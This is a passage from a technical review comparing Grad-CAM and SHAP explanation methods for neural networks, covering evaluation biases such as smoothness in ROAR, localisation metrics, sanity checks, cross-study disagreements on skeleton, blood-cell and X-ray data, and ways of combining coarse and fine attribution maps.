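ROAR and ROAD share a bias that matters a great deal for comparing Grad-CAM with SHAP. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species without using any explanation at all. In one condition they removed scattered random pixels, and in the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. The retrained networks had the following accuracy:

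| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

Neither pattern contains information about a network, yet the rectangle scores far better on ROAR. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can infer most of a bird from the pixels between the gaps, but not what was behind a rectangle. A map whose high values form one blob has the same advantage.

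They then blurred attribution maps from several methods before running the tests. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about what the network did. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, although some of the differences were small. Blurring had no clear effect on Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth. Before blurring, the maps' smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

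A small example in the same paper shows that an explanation can lose all connection with the network and still score better. Each image has two pixels that are independently 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. The attribution marks the first pixel for half of the models and the second for the other half, and ROAR sets the marked pixel to zero. The best possible accuracy over both kinds of model is 75%. If every attribution is replaced with one that always marks the first pixel, accuracy falls to 50%. This counts as an improvement under ROAR, even though the new attribution is the same for all models and so contains no information about any of them.

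This bias casts doubt on some published rankings. In ROAR tests on small photographs in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own fine-grained method and much better than Deep SHAP. Smoothing the paper's own map raised its score to Grad-CAM's level. Song and colleagues ask researchers to report how smooth each map is along with its score, but they don't recommend abandoning these tests.

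### Overlap with annotations

Localisation tests compare a map with a box or outline drawn by a person. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the box. Energy measures calculate the share of the map's total positive value that falls inside the box. Intersection over union marks the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area that is both marked and inside the box by the total area that is marked, inside the box, or both.

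These measures can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Suppose that the box around a horse covers 10,000 pixels. A coarse heatmap marks 12,000 pixels, of which 9,000 are inside the box. A fine attribution marks only 1,000 pixels, along the horse's outline and around its eyes, and all of them are inside. If every marked pixel has the same value, the scores are:

| | Share inside the box | Intersection over union |
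|---|---|---|
| Coarse heatmap | 9,000/12,000 = 0.75 | 9,000/13,000 = 0.69 |
| Fine attribution | 1,000/1,000 = 1.00 | 1,000/10,000 = 0.10 |

The fine map scores lower on overlap because it doesn't fill the box, even though a network may well recognise a horse from its outline. Both maps would score a hit in the pointing game if their highest values were on the horse, but nothing else in the map affects the result. The pointing game is also easy to pass when objects are large, since if a box covers 40% of the image, a random pixel falls inside it 40% of the time.

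*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) measured how well seven explanation methods located abnormalities that radiologists had outlined, and compared the results with those of other radiologists doing the same task. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect because Grad-CAM computes its maps on a coarse grid. The gap doesn't show how much of the error was in the maps, since even an accurate map can score poorly if the classifier relies on a shortcut.

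### Tasks with a known answer

To get around this, researchers can build images in which they know what the network should use. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) start with a grid version of the pointing game. They join four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. An explanation for one of the classes should mark the photograph of that class. Its score is the share of positive attribution that falls there, so a uniform map scores 0.25.

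However, a low score may again be due to the network rather than the explanation method. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog can raise the class score of the first, and a faithful map will then mark both. Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The other three photographs cannot affect its class score, so any attribution to them must be wrong. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM wrongly marked both corners because it averages the gradients, which is also why it marked the blind strip in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. LayerCAM, which does not average the gradients, avoided the error.

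Methods that use gradients with respect to pixels were almost perfect on DiFull because those gradients are zero for the disconnected photographs. The same methods did poorly on the ordinary grid, where their maps were so noisy that positive values were nearly as common outside the right photograph as inside it. Passing DiFull therefore rules out one kind of error, but it doesn't show that a map identifies the right pixels within the photograph.

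Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, object to known-answer tests that train a network on synthetic data, because the network may not learn the intended features. They instead take a trained network and construct features to suit it. Starting from an image of random noise, they adjust the pixels of a small patch until the network gives a high score to a chosen class. They can also require that a second patch has no effect on that score, whether or not the first is present. A correct explanation should give this second patch no credit, so the set-up tests the dummy axiom of Shapley's theory. In another set-up, either of two patches alone produces the full score, and a good explanation should credit both equally. These tests give more control but are less realistic, since patches on random noise look nothing like the photographs on which people use these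 methods.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, gain more control by replacing images with short sequences of symbols. A logical formula made of AND, OR and XOR gates determines the label, where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. Some of the symbols play no part in the formula. The researchers generated every possible input for 21 such datasets, trained small convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results on the models that were 100% accurate.

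Their most direct measure is how often at least one input that the formula needs scores lower than an irrelevant one. Averaged over the classes, this happened in 26% of cases for Integrated Gradients, the best of the 14 methods, and 53% for the worst. The rate was 45% for Kernel SHAP and 46% for Grad-CAM. The methods had the most trouble with XOR, because whether one input of an XOR gate helps or hurts depends on the others, and a single number per input cannot express that.

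This measure is strict, since one noisy irrelevant input is enough for a failure. The datasets also lack the smoothness of photographs, so the rankings may not carry over to images. But the study shows that the pattern of removal can leak information in data other than images too. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked the inputs that scored no higher than the irrelevant ones, then retrained the networks. On average, the new networks were 4 to 21 percentage points more accurate, depending on the method, than the best guess from the remaining inputs. The extra information must have come from which inputs were masked.

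### Randomisation tests

Another approach changes the network instead of the image. An explanation that looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the explanation at each stage with the original. The second test trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

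Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the output of Guided Backpropagation by a Grad-CAM heatmap. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image without any network. The sharp object outlines that people had found convincing came from the photograph.

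Whether a method passed also depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised many layers, Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When they took the signs into account, the similarity vanished almost as soon as the top layers were random. This matters for SHAP maps, which people often read by colour, because the object's shape may remain visible when the division into red and blue has become meaningless. Grad-CAM passed, but its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed when measured by structural similarity, an index that compares local patterns of brightness.

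Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the result depends on the task. For a picture of a handwritten digit, a trained network should produce a map of the digit, but a random one may too, because the picture contains nothing else to mark. The two maps can therefore be alike even if the method is sensitive to the network.

To test this, they made tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, each image joined two small photographs in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group of classes. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso when the network was trained on this task, but marked both photographs when the network was random. An edge detector would have marked both every time, so Guided Backpropagation does use the network, at least in this case. Their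 evidence is a set of example maps that have to be judged by eye, and they tested only plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The evidence weakens the case for banning Guided Backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs, where the original failures remain.

The reply also implies that passing the test means little. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on the new tasks, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. Later researchers have revised the weight test to make it less sensitive to noise, for instance by averaging explanations over noisy copies of the image. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, applied the original test and two revisions to Grad-CAM. All the similarity scores were zero or very small, however well or badly the network was trained.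 They attribute these scores, which would normally be an excellent result, to a known problem with noise, and conclude that these tests are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

### When measures disagree

Since the tests measure different things, a method can score well on one and poorly on another. Rong and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found very little agreement between removal tests that don't retrain the model. In their LATEC benchmark, Klein and colleagues (2024) applied 20 measures to 17 explanation methods and found a high risk that conflicting measures make the rankings unreliable. Göller and colleagues summarise that work as finding no clear winner. A researcher who tries several measures and reports only one can therefore often end up with one that favours their preferred method, even unintentionally.

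In their own study, Göller and colleagues found that the conclusion can depend on the measure even for a single method. They trained three types of network on parts of ImageNet and saved each at ten stages of training, which gave 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. They explained each one's predictions with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, which looks for recurring patterns in the activations and estimates how much each pattern matters.

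One of their measures, Faithfulness Correlation, removes sets of features and checks whether the prediction falls more when the removed features have higher scores. It showed no consistent trend with accuracy for either Grad-CAM or CRAFT. They also tested CRAFT with ROAR and a deletion test that removes the most important concepts first. Both measures improved during training for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but not for VGG16. They conclude that explanations of the more complex networks become more faithful with training. That conclusion rests on two of the three measures, both of which they ran only on CRAFT. They also say in their summary that explanations became less sensitive to small changes in the image, but for Grad-CAM sensitivity rose with accuracy, steeply for VGG16 and ResNet50.

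Evaluating explanations in several settings and reporting all the results guards against picking a convenient one. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that combines rankings from many settings. Combining rankings doesn't remove a bias that the settings share, so if most of them favour smooth maps, the combined ranking will too.

### Comparing a coarse map with a fine one

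Ordinary tests cannot separate the effect of Grad-CAM's lower resolution from the effects of its other differences from pixel-level SHAP. Deleting the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest removes one or two blocks from the photograph, while deleting the top 10% under SHAP may remove thousands of scattered dots. As the bird photographs showed, a retrained network performs far worse when blocks are removed than when scattered dots are.

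With the original network, fine maps may have the advantage instead. Removing 10% of the pixels at random leaves a gap in 61% of 3 × 3 patches, the size of a typical filter, whereas removing a square block of the same area affects only about 11% of them. Scattered gaps can therefore disturb the early layers across the whole image, including areas unrelated to the class. A fine map could then get a good deletion score merely because its pixels are scattered.

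The deletion curve also depends on how the heatmap is enlarged. Deletion needs an order for 50,176 pixels, but a 7 × 7 heatmap has only 49 values. The first 1% of the pixels is 502 pixels, less than half of one cell. Their values differ only because the software interpolates between cells, so their order of deletion has nothing to do with the network. If ReLU sets 30 of the 49 cells to zero, up to 60% of the pixels may tie, and their order depends on the sorting routine, which may go through the image from top to bottom. The start and end of the curve are then largely arbitrary.

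One remedy is to apply both methods to the same layer. When Rao and colleagues did this for several methods, much of Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared. On the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients located the right photograph in the grid about as well as Grad-CAM did. At the pixel level, Integrated Gradients did poorly on the grid, but after heavy blurring it did better than Grad-CAM on one network, VGG19. The two methods also agreed more on which grids were easy, with the rank correlation between their scores rising from 0.3 to 0.78. Blurring helped a simpler method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, on VGG19 but not on networks with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the activations.

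For SHAP and Grad-CAM, the simplest fair test is to add up the SHAP values in each square of the 7 × 7 grid and delete whole squares for both methods. Both methods should explain the same class score, and both tests should use the same fill and treat negative values in the same way. If Grad-CAM's lead disappears, it came from the difference in resolution.

This comparison does not test the detail inside each square, which is the reason for using a fine map. One way to test it is to rearrange the SHAP values within each square, which leaves the square's total unchanged. If the original map does no better than the rearranged one, there is no evidence from this test that the fine detail is useful. Random shuffling would make the map rougher and so bring back the bias towards smooth maps. Mirroring the values within each square avoids most of this problem, because it moves the detail to the wrong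 place but leaves the pattern about as smooth as before.

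## Do Grad-CAM and SHAP agree when applied to the same model?

Grad-CAM and SHAP usually disagree in the few studies that have run both and measured the results. The studies also differ on which method performs better, which isn't surprising given how differently they test them.

### Human movement

The most direct comparison is *Choose your explanation*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in 2025. In it, Tempel and colleagues explain the predictions of networks that classify human movement from skeletons, which list the positions of body points, such as knees and wrists, in each video frame. One dataset, NTU RGB+D 60, has 56,880 recordings of 60 everyday actions. They explain predictions for three of these actions, including picking something up and putting on a shoe. The other dataset has 557 videos of infants aged 9 to 18 weeks with risk factors for cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement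 and posture. The model for these videos estimates from five-second windows whether the infant has the disorder.

Both models are graph convolutional networks. They combine body points that the skeleton connects, much as an ordinary convolution combines neighbouring pixels, and they learn a weight for each connection. Four branches process position, velocity, acceleration and bones, then merge into a main branch. The feature maps keep a separate place for each body point, so Grad-CAM can score every point at every moment. Tempel and colleagues computed it in the main branch, at a convolution over time and at the attention layer after it.

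They computed SHAP values with Deep SHAP, using 100 random training samples as the baseline. Their graphics card could hold only 20 samples at once, so they ran Deep SHAP five times and combined the results. A body point's total is the sum of its SHAP values for the four kinds of input.

The two methods ranked the body points differently on both datasets. In a recording of someone picking something up, SHAP gave the most credit to the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM marked the left arm and leg at the same moment. The methods agreed somewhat on the infants. For one infant with cerebral palsy, both SHAP and Grad-CAM at the attention layer ranked the two knees highest. But the Grad-CAM rankings also differed between the two layers. These comparisons come from plots of the rankings, so the size of the disagreement is hard to judge.

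Tempel and colleagues suggest that SHAP gives the "why" and Grad-CAM the "where", but this distinction can't explain why the two methods rank the same body points differently.

### Which ranking was better?

The researchers disturbed up to ten body points in the order of importance each method gave them and measured how much worse the model became. Both rankings did more damage than a random order. On the activity model, SHAP's top points at first did at least as much damage as Grad-CAM's. But SHAP's damage levelled off after about six points for picking something up and four for putting on a shoe, and Grad-CAM's points did more damage overall for all three actions. The researchers also disturbed the least important points, which should do little damage if the ranking is good. On this test, SHAP did better than Grad-CAM for picking something up and slightly worse for the other two actions.

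On the infant model, performance fell sharply once four of the points that Grad-CAM ranked highest at the convolution layer were disturbed, and fell steadily as SHAP's points were disturbed. Grad-CAM at the attention layer gave erratic results. The model's attention layer selects important frames and activates all the body points in them together, so it provides little information about which points matter.

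A weakness of this test is that it changed the network's learned connections instead of the input skeletons, so the network whose performance the researchers measured was no longer quite the one they had explained. They say that the test may favour Grad-CAM. A plausible reason is that changing the wrist's connections also disrupts the information the wrist passes on from the elbow. Grad-CAM scores points after the network has mixed information between them, while SHAP scores the input coordinates. A point whose own coordinates matter little may still pass on important information from other points, and a method does better on this test if it identifies such points.

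They also argue that SHAP is better for explaining individual inputs, because Grad-CAM's values in the four input branches hardly correlate with those at the main attention layer (rank correlations between −0.14 and 0.16). This is good evidence that Grad-CAM's results depend on the layer, but it can't show that SHAP is right, because SHAP isn't part of the comparison. The main attention layer is also a poor reference for the infant model, where it gave erratic results. Even the convolution layer that did well in the perturbation test has a correlation of −0.13 with it.

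SHAP was much slower. The runtimes were:

| Data | Grad-CAM, one layer | SHAP, one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Infants, both classes | 0.35 hours | 3.25 hours |
| Activities, one class | 0.06 hours | 3.22 hours |

All five runs would take about 16 hours on either dataset, or roughly 46 and 270 times as long as Grad-CAM.

### The opposite result on falls

Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, also used skeletons from NTU RGB+D but found SHAP ahead. They removed the inputs with the highest scores and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On their measure, where higher is better, SHAP scored 0.89 and Grad-CAM 0.82. The main differences from the earlier test are:

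| | Tempel and colleagues | Saleh and Tabatabaei |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Graph convolutional network | LSTM, which reads the frames in sequence |
| What they disturbed | Learned connections | Input coordinates, set to zero |
| Unit | A body point throughout the recording | A body point in a single frame |
| What they measured | Classification performance | Confidence in the prediction |

SHAP estimates something close to the effect of removing inputs, so this protocol probably favours SHAP, just as disturbing the connections favours Grad-CAM. It also creates unrealistic data. The researchers had centred each skeleton on the hip, so setting a knee's coordinates to zero makes the knee jump to the hip for one frame, and a network may react to the jump itself.

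The choice of network matters at least as much. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) receives each frame as a list of 75 numbers, three for each of 25 body points, and mixes them immediately. Its internal activations are separated by frame but not by body point. Standard Grad-CAM can therefore show which frames mattered, but it must give all 25 points in a frame the same score. In a test that removes single points from single frames, it cannot rank the knee above the wrist. The graph network kept the points separate, so Grad-CAM could score them individually.

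The two scores may not even belong to the same network. Saleh and Tabatabaei write in one place that they applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network, and in another that all the methods explained identical predictions. If Grad-CAM did run on a convolutional network, its score shouldn't be compared with SHAP's 0.89 on the LSTM. They also report a SHAP score of 0.80 for a simple convolutional network over time. If Grad-CAM ran on that same network, it scored higher than SHAP, 0.82 to 0.80.

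Their own method, which averages the SHAP values of neighbouring frames, scores 0.85 with three frames, 0.91 with five and 0.93 with seven. SHAP without averaging scores 0.89, so averaging apparently lowers the score with three frames but raises it with five or seven. They don't explain why. Since averaging three frames can change the score by 0.04, a lead of 0.07 over Grad-CAM is weak evidence that SHAP is more faithful.

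### Comparisons on images

Kanamugire and Djoumessi compared the methods on microscope images of blood cells, using three convolutional networks that detect malaria with about 96% accuracy. They divided each image into 196 patches and inserted or deleted whole patches for every method, so SHAP's scattered pixels had no advantage or disadvantage over Grad-CAM's blobs. On 100 images, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and gradient-based SHAP all did better than a random patch order. The paper reports the results as curves without area scores, so the four methods are hard to rank.

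The maps looked different. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM marked the middle of the cell, where the parasite was, while the SHAP map for ResNet-18 had high values scattered over the whole image. But the researchers measured agreement only between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, and between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, so the study has no measure of how much Grad-CAM and SHAP agree.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of scores in *DeepFaith*. They trained a network to produce explanations and compared it with 14 existing methods on photographs and retinal scans, using three classifiers for each. They ranked the methods on ten measures of faithfulness and averaged the ranks. Grad-CAM's average rank was better than Kernel SHAP's on three of the six tasks and worse on the other three.

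The tie hides a consistent pattern. These are the deletion and insertion scores for the four tasks with convolutional networks:

| Task | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Kernel SHAP | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, EfficientNet | 0.270 | 0.303 | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Retina, ResNet | 0.261 | 0.343 | 0.667 | 0.734 |
| Photographs, EfficientNet | 0.099 | 0.158 | 0.404 | 0.554 |
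| Photographs, ResNet | 0.088 | 0.164 | 0.367 | 0.435 |

Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion, so Grad-CAM does better than Kernel SHAP on deletion in all four tasks but worse on insertion in all four. A paper that reported only one of these measures would have found the same method better on every task.

The average rank is also inconclusive, because it counts deletion about three times and so favors whichever method does well on deletion. Region Perturbation, another of the measures, is the average fall in the prediction as patches disappear, which is almost exactly the original prediction minus the deletion score. IROF is roughly that same fall divided by the original prediction.

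The version of SHAP also changes the result. Deep SHAP had a better average rank than Grad-CAM on four of the six tasks, and Expected Gradients, which is essentially Gradient SHAP, did on five. Kernel SHAP was at a disadvantage because Guo and colleagues gave it only ten samples per image, and ten masked images cannot determine separate values for the 196 patches in each explanation. Using so few samples also made Kernel SHAP look faster. It took five to seven times as long as Grad-CAM in two of the tasks they timed, a much smaller gap than with the skeletons.

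One of the six results, for photographs with DeiT (a vision transformer), is hard to check because its detailed scores are an exact copy of those for retinal scans with EfficientNet. Grad-CAM is ahead in the copied scores, but Kernel SHAP is ahead in the summary. The copied scores are probably the mistake, since another part of the paper gives different scores for DeiT on photographs.

### Disagreement beyond this pair

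Explanations of the same prediction often conflict in practice. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which 84% of practitioners had encountered such conflicts. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients often contradicted each other on four real-world datasets, and practitioners relied on rules of thumb because they had no agreed way to choose between them. None of these three methods belongs to the CAM family. Fine-grained methods therefore disagree with each other too, so the difference between coarse and fine-grained methods alone does not explain disagreement between Grad-CAM and SHAP.

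CAM methods also disagree among themselves. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, the stage that adapts the whole network to the task. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their main measure is the overlap between the areas that the two heatmaps mark, and they also report the correlation between the heatmaps:

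| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. They conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method.

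Their numbers also support naming the measure used. When stability is measured by correlation instead of overlap, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods, and InceptionV3 drops from first to last under LayerCAM. This is possibly because overlap rewards large marked areas. Two unrelated maps that each mark 80% of the image share 64% of it and together cover 96%, for an overlap of 0.67. Elangovan and Ting did not test SHAP, so their study offers no direct evidence on whether Grad-CAM and SHAP agree. It does show that even two methods closely related to Grad-CAM can lead to different conclusions about which model to trust.

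### What a disagreement can mean

If SHAP attributes a prediction to the head and Grad-CAM attributes it to the left arm, both may be right, because they measure different things. When the arm is in the same position in most of the background samples, replacing it changes little, so SHAP gives it a low score even if the network responds strongly to it. Running SHAP again with different background samples would show whether this is the cause. If the arm's score rises, the earlier low score depended on the original samples.

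The maps may also disagree because one of them is inaccurate. In the skeleton study, each of the five SHAP runs used a different part of the background set, so comparing their rankings would show roughly how much SHAP varies by chance. If the runs differ from each other as much as they differ from Grad-CAM, that variation is enough to explain the disagreement with Grad-CAM. Combining the five runs should reduce it by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five). If Grad-CAM differs greatly from HiResCAM at the same layer, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is a likely source of error.

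The third possibility is that the model is unstable. Two training runs may produce networks that are equally accurate but rely on different evidence, and a small change to the image may switch a single network from one cue to another. Retraining the network a few times and explaining each version with both methods can help identify instability. If the two maps change together, the networks probably rely on different evidence, but if only one map changes, the method that produced it is the more likely cause.

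However, an unstable heatmap does not establish that the model is unstable. When Kanamugire and Djoumessi added a little noise to the malaria images, Grad-CAM's ranking of pixels stayed close to the original (the correlation was above 0.9), but it changed a lot as the noise increased. For some networks, the ranking changed this much while the predictions remained largely accurate. The network may have used different evidence in the noisy images, or Grad-CAM may have failed to identify the evidence it used. Similarly, fine-tuning the chest X-ray networks changed their weights, so a heatmap that changed may have been correct both before and after fine-tuning.

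The quickest check for a single important prediction is to replace the movement in each disputed region, first the head and then the arm, with natural movement from another recording and compare the results. Replacing both together is also useful, in case either one alone is enough for the prediction.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Kanamugire and Djoumessi describe pixels that two methods mark independently as stronger evidence of importance, but how much stronger depends on whether the methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each method marks an irrelevant region 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both mark it only 4% of the time, so agreement is informative, but if they always err together, that figure rises to 20% and the second map adds nothing.

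Closely related methods often make the same errors. In the experiment with the blind strip, four CAM methods all highlighted part of the strip, so someone who saw only their agreement would have confidently accepted a wrong explanation. Agreement between Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP calls for the same caution.

Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP have less in common than two CAM methods do, so their agreement is better evidence. But both still depend on the same network and the same choice of class, and both can miss redundant evidence. In the earlier example, Grad-CAM highlighted neither horse, and SHAP also attributes nothing to them if its baseline is a blurred image in which the network still recognises them.

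Some agreement is also due to chance. In the malaria study, a pixel counts as marked if its value is more than one standard deviation above the map's average. If two unrelated maps had normally distributed values, each would mark about 16% of the pixels, and they would overlap on about 2.5%, or some 1,260 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. These pixels would be scattered like noise, which is how the researchers describe the agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

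Chance agreement is higher still when the object is always in the middle. Two maps that each mark a random 30% of the image have an expected overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.18. If both are confined to the central half of the image but are otherwise random, it rises to about 0.43. A simple control is to compare the Grad-CAM map for one image with the SHAP map for another image of the same class. Only agreement beyond that level is evidence about the particular prediction.

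## How are the two combined, and what does combining add?

Researchers combine a coarse heatmap with a fine-grained attribution in four main ways. They show the maps side by side, multiply them, use the heatmap to decide where to compute fine attributions, or average the maps. A combined map takes more computation than either component, so to be worth using it has to outperform the better one, but some papers only show that it outperforms the worse one.

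### Side by side

Showing both maps discards no information. The SHAP values keep their signs and still satisfy completeness. But readers have no rule for what to conclude when the maps disagree, which they usually do.

This design is common in medical imaging. Gharaibeh (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability in brain tumor detection*, applied Grad-CAM and SHAP to a network that classifies brain MRI scans as showing one of three types of tumour or no tumour. In the abstract, Gharaibeh calls the methods complementary and writes that together they "confirmed the reliability and interpretability of the model". The only measurements in the abstract are the network's accuracies of 99.95%, 99.08% and 98.78% on the training, validation and test scans. These accuracies don't depend on the maps, and a network that relied on a shortcut could also reach them.

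Example maps also don't show whether either method adds anything to the other. If Grad-CAM and SHAP both mark the tumour, that shows only that they agree on that scan. A test of complementarity would start from scans where they differ. One could pick regions to which SHAP gives a high value and Grad-CAM gives none, fill them with healthy tissue, and count how often the prediction changes. If it changes much more often than for regions that neither method marks, SHAP is finding evidence that Grad-CAM misses.

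### Guided Grad-CAM

The oldest merged map is Guided Grad-CAM, from the Grad-CAM paper itself. Its fine-grained component, Guided Backpropagation, works back from the class score to the pixels, as an ordinary gradient computation does, but it treats ReLUs differently. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, set out the rules. A plain gradient becomes zero at any ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass, because a slight change in that input would leave the ReLU's output at zero. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and removes negative gradients instead. Guided Backpropagation does both. With invented numbers for four ReLUs, the rules give:

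| Input to the ReLU | Gradient arriving from later layers | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing negative gradients often makes the picture cleaner, but the result no longer measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed. In the third row, raising the input would lower the score, and Guided Backpropagation discards that information. The picture also looks nearly the same for "dog" and "cat", probably in part because the same ReLUs are active for both.

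To make Guided Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the heatmap for the chosen class to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map for the same class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the heatmap removes the animal that wasn't chosen, and Guided Backpropagation adds details such as stripes and whiskers. Replacing Guided Backpropagation with Deconvolution gave similar but noisier results.

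### What the human studies compared

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one, 43 workers saw maps of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object and had to say which of the two each map depicted. There were 90 combinations of image and class, each with four maps, and nine ratings for every map. The workers' accuracy was:

| Fine map | On its own | Multiplied by Grad-CAM |
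|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% | 61.23% |

The paper also says that Guided Grad-CAM did best, so one of the two identical figures may be an error. Guessing between two objects is right 50% of the time, so workers could not tell from Guided Backpropagation alone which class the visualization was for. Adding the heatmap let them do so, but with accuracy only 11 percentage points above guessing.

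In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20, but the workers only saw images that both networks had classified correctly. The average rating was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

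Both studies compare a fine map with and without a coarse heatmap as a mask. They show that the heatmap improves Guided Backpropagation, but no group saw the heatmap alone, so they can't show that the combination is better than the heatmap. Workers might have named the class just as well from a plain Grad-CAM heatmap.

In a further experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues tested all three maps. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs, measured how much covering each patch changed the class score, and compared the results with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying the first two maps to produce the third raised the correlation by 0.093 over Guided Backpropagation but only 0.007 over Grad-CAM.

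Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed them, which may explain why the fine map added so little. The heatmap probably supplied the class information, while much of the fine detail came from the photograph. If so, a tiger cat's stripes would appear in the merged map whether or not the network used them.

The reliability ratings are also hard to interpret because the workers may have been rating the sharpness of the maps. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, whereas VGG-16's are three pixels wide and move one at a time, so fine maps from AlexNet tend to look rougher. Comparing two networks with the same design but different accuracy would have been a fairer test.

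### Multiplying SHAP values by a heatmap

Guided Backpropagation doesn't satisfy completeness, so multiplying it by a heatmap loses no guarantee. SHAP does. In the horse photograph with three regions, the Shapley values were 0.467, 0.267 and 0.067. Suppose that the heatmap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives the same regions 1, 0.2 and 0:

| Region | SHAP value | Heatmap | Product | Product rescaled to the original sum |
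|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 0.467 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.718 |
| Rest of the horse | 0.267 | 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| Background | 0.067 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.8 | | 0.52 | 0.8 |

The products sum to 0.52 instead of 0.8. Most of the missing 0.28 comes from the rest of the horse, which the heatmap marks only faintly. The background loses all its credit, so if it contained the photographer's tag, the merged map would hide a shortcut that SHAP had found. Rescaling the products restores the sum, but the results still can't be read as contributions to the probability. The head gets 0.718, although it never adds more than 0.7, whichever regions are already visible.

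Multiplication affects negative SHAP values most. Grad-CAM's ReLU leaves a region blank if it counts against the class, so where the heatmap correctly leaves such a region blank, multiplying by it sets the region's negative SHAP value to zero. This removes the signed evidence that was the main reason for adding SHAP.

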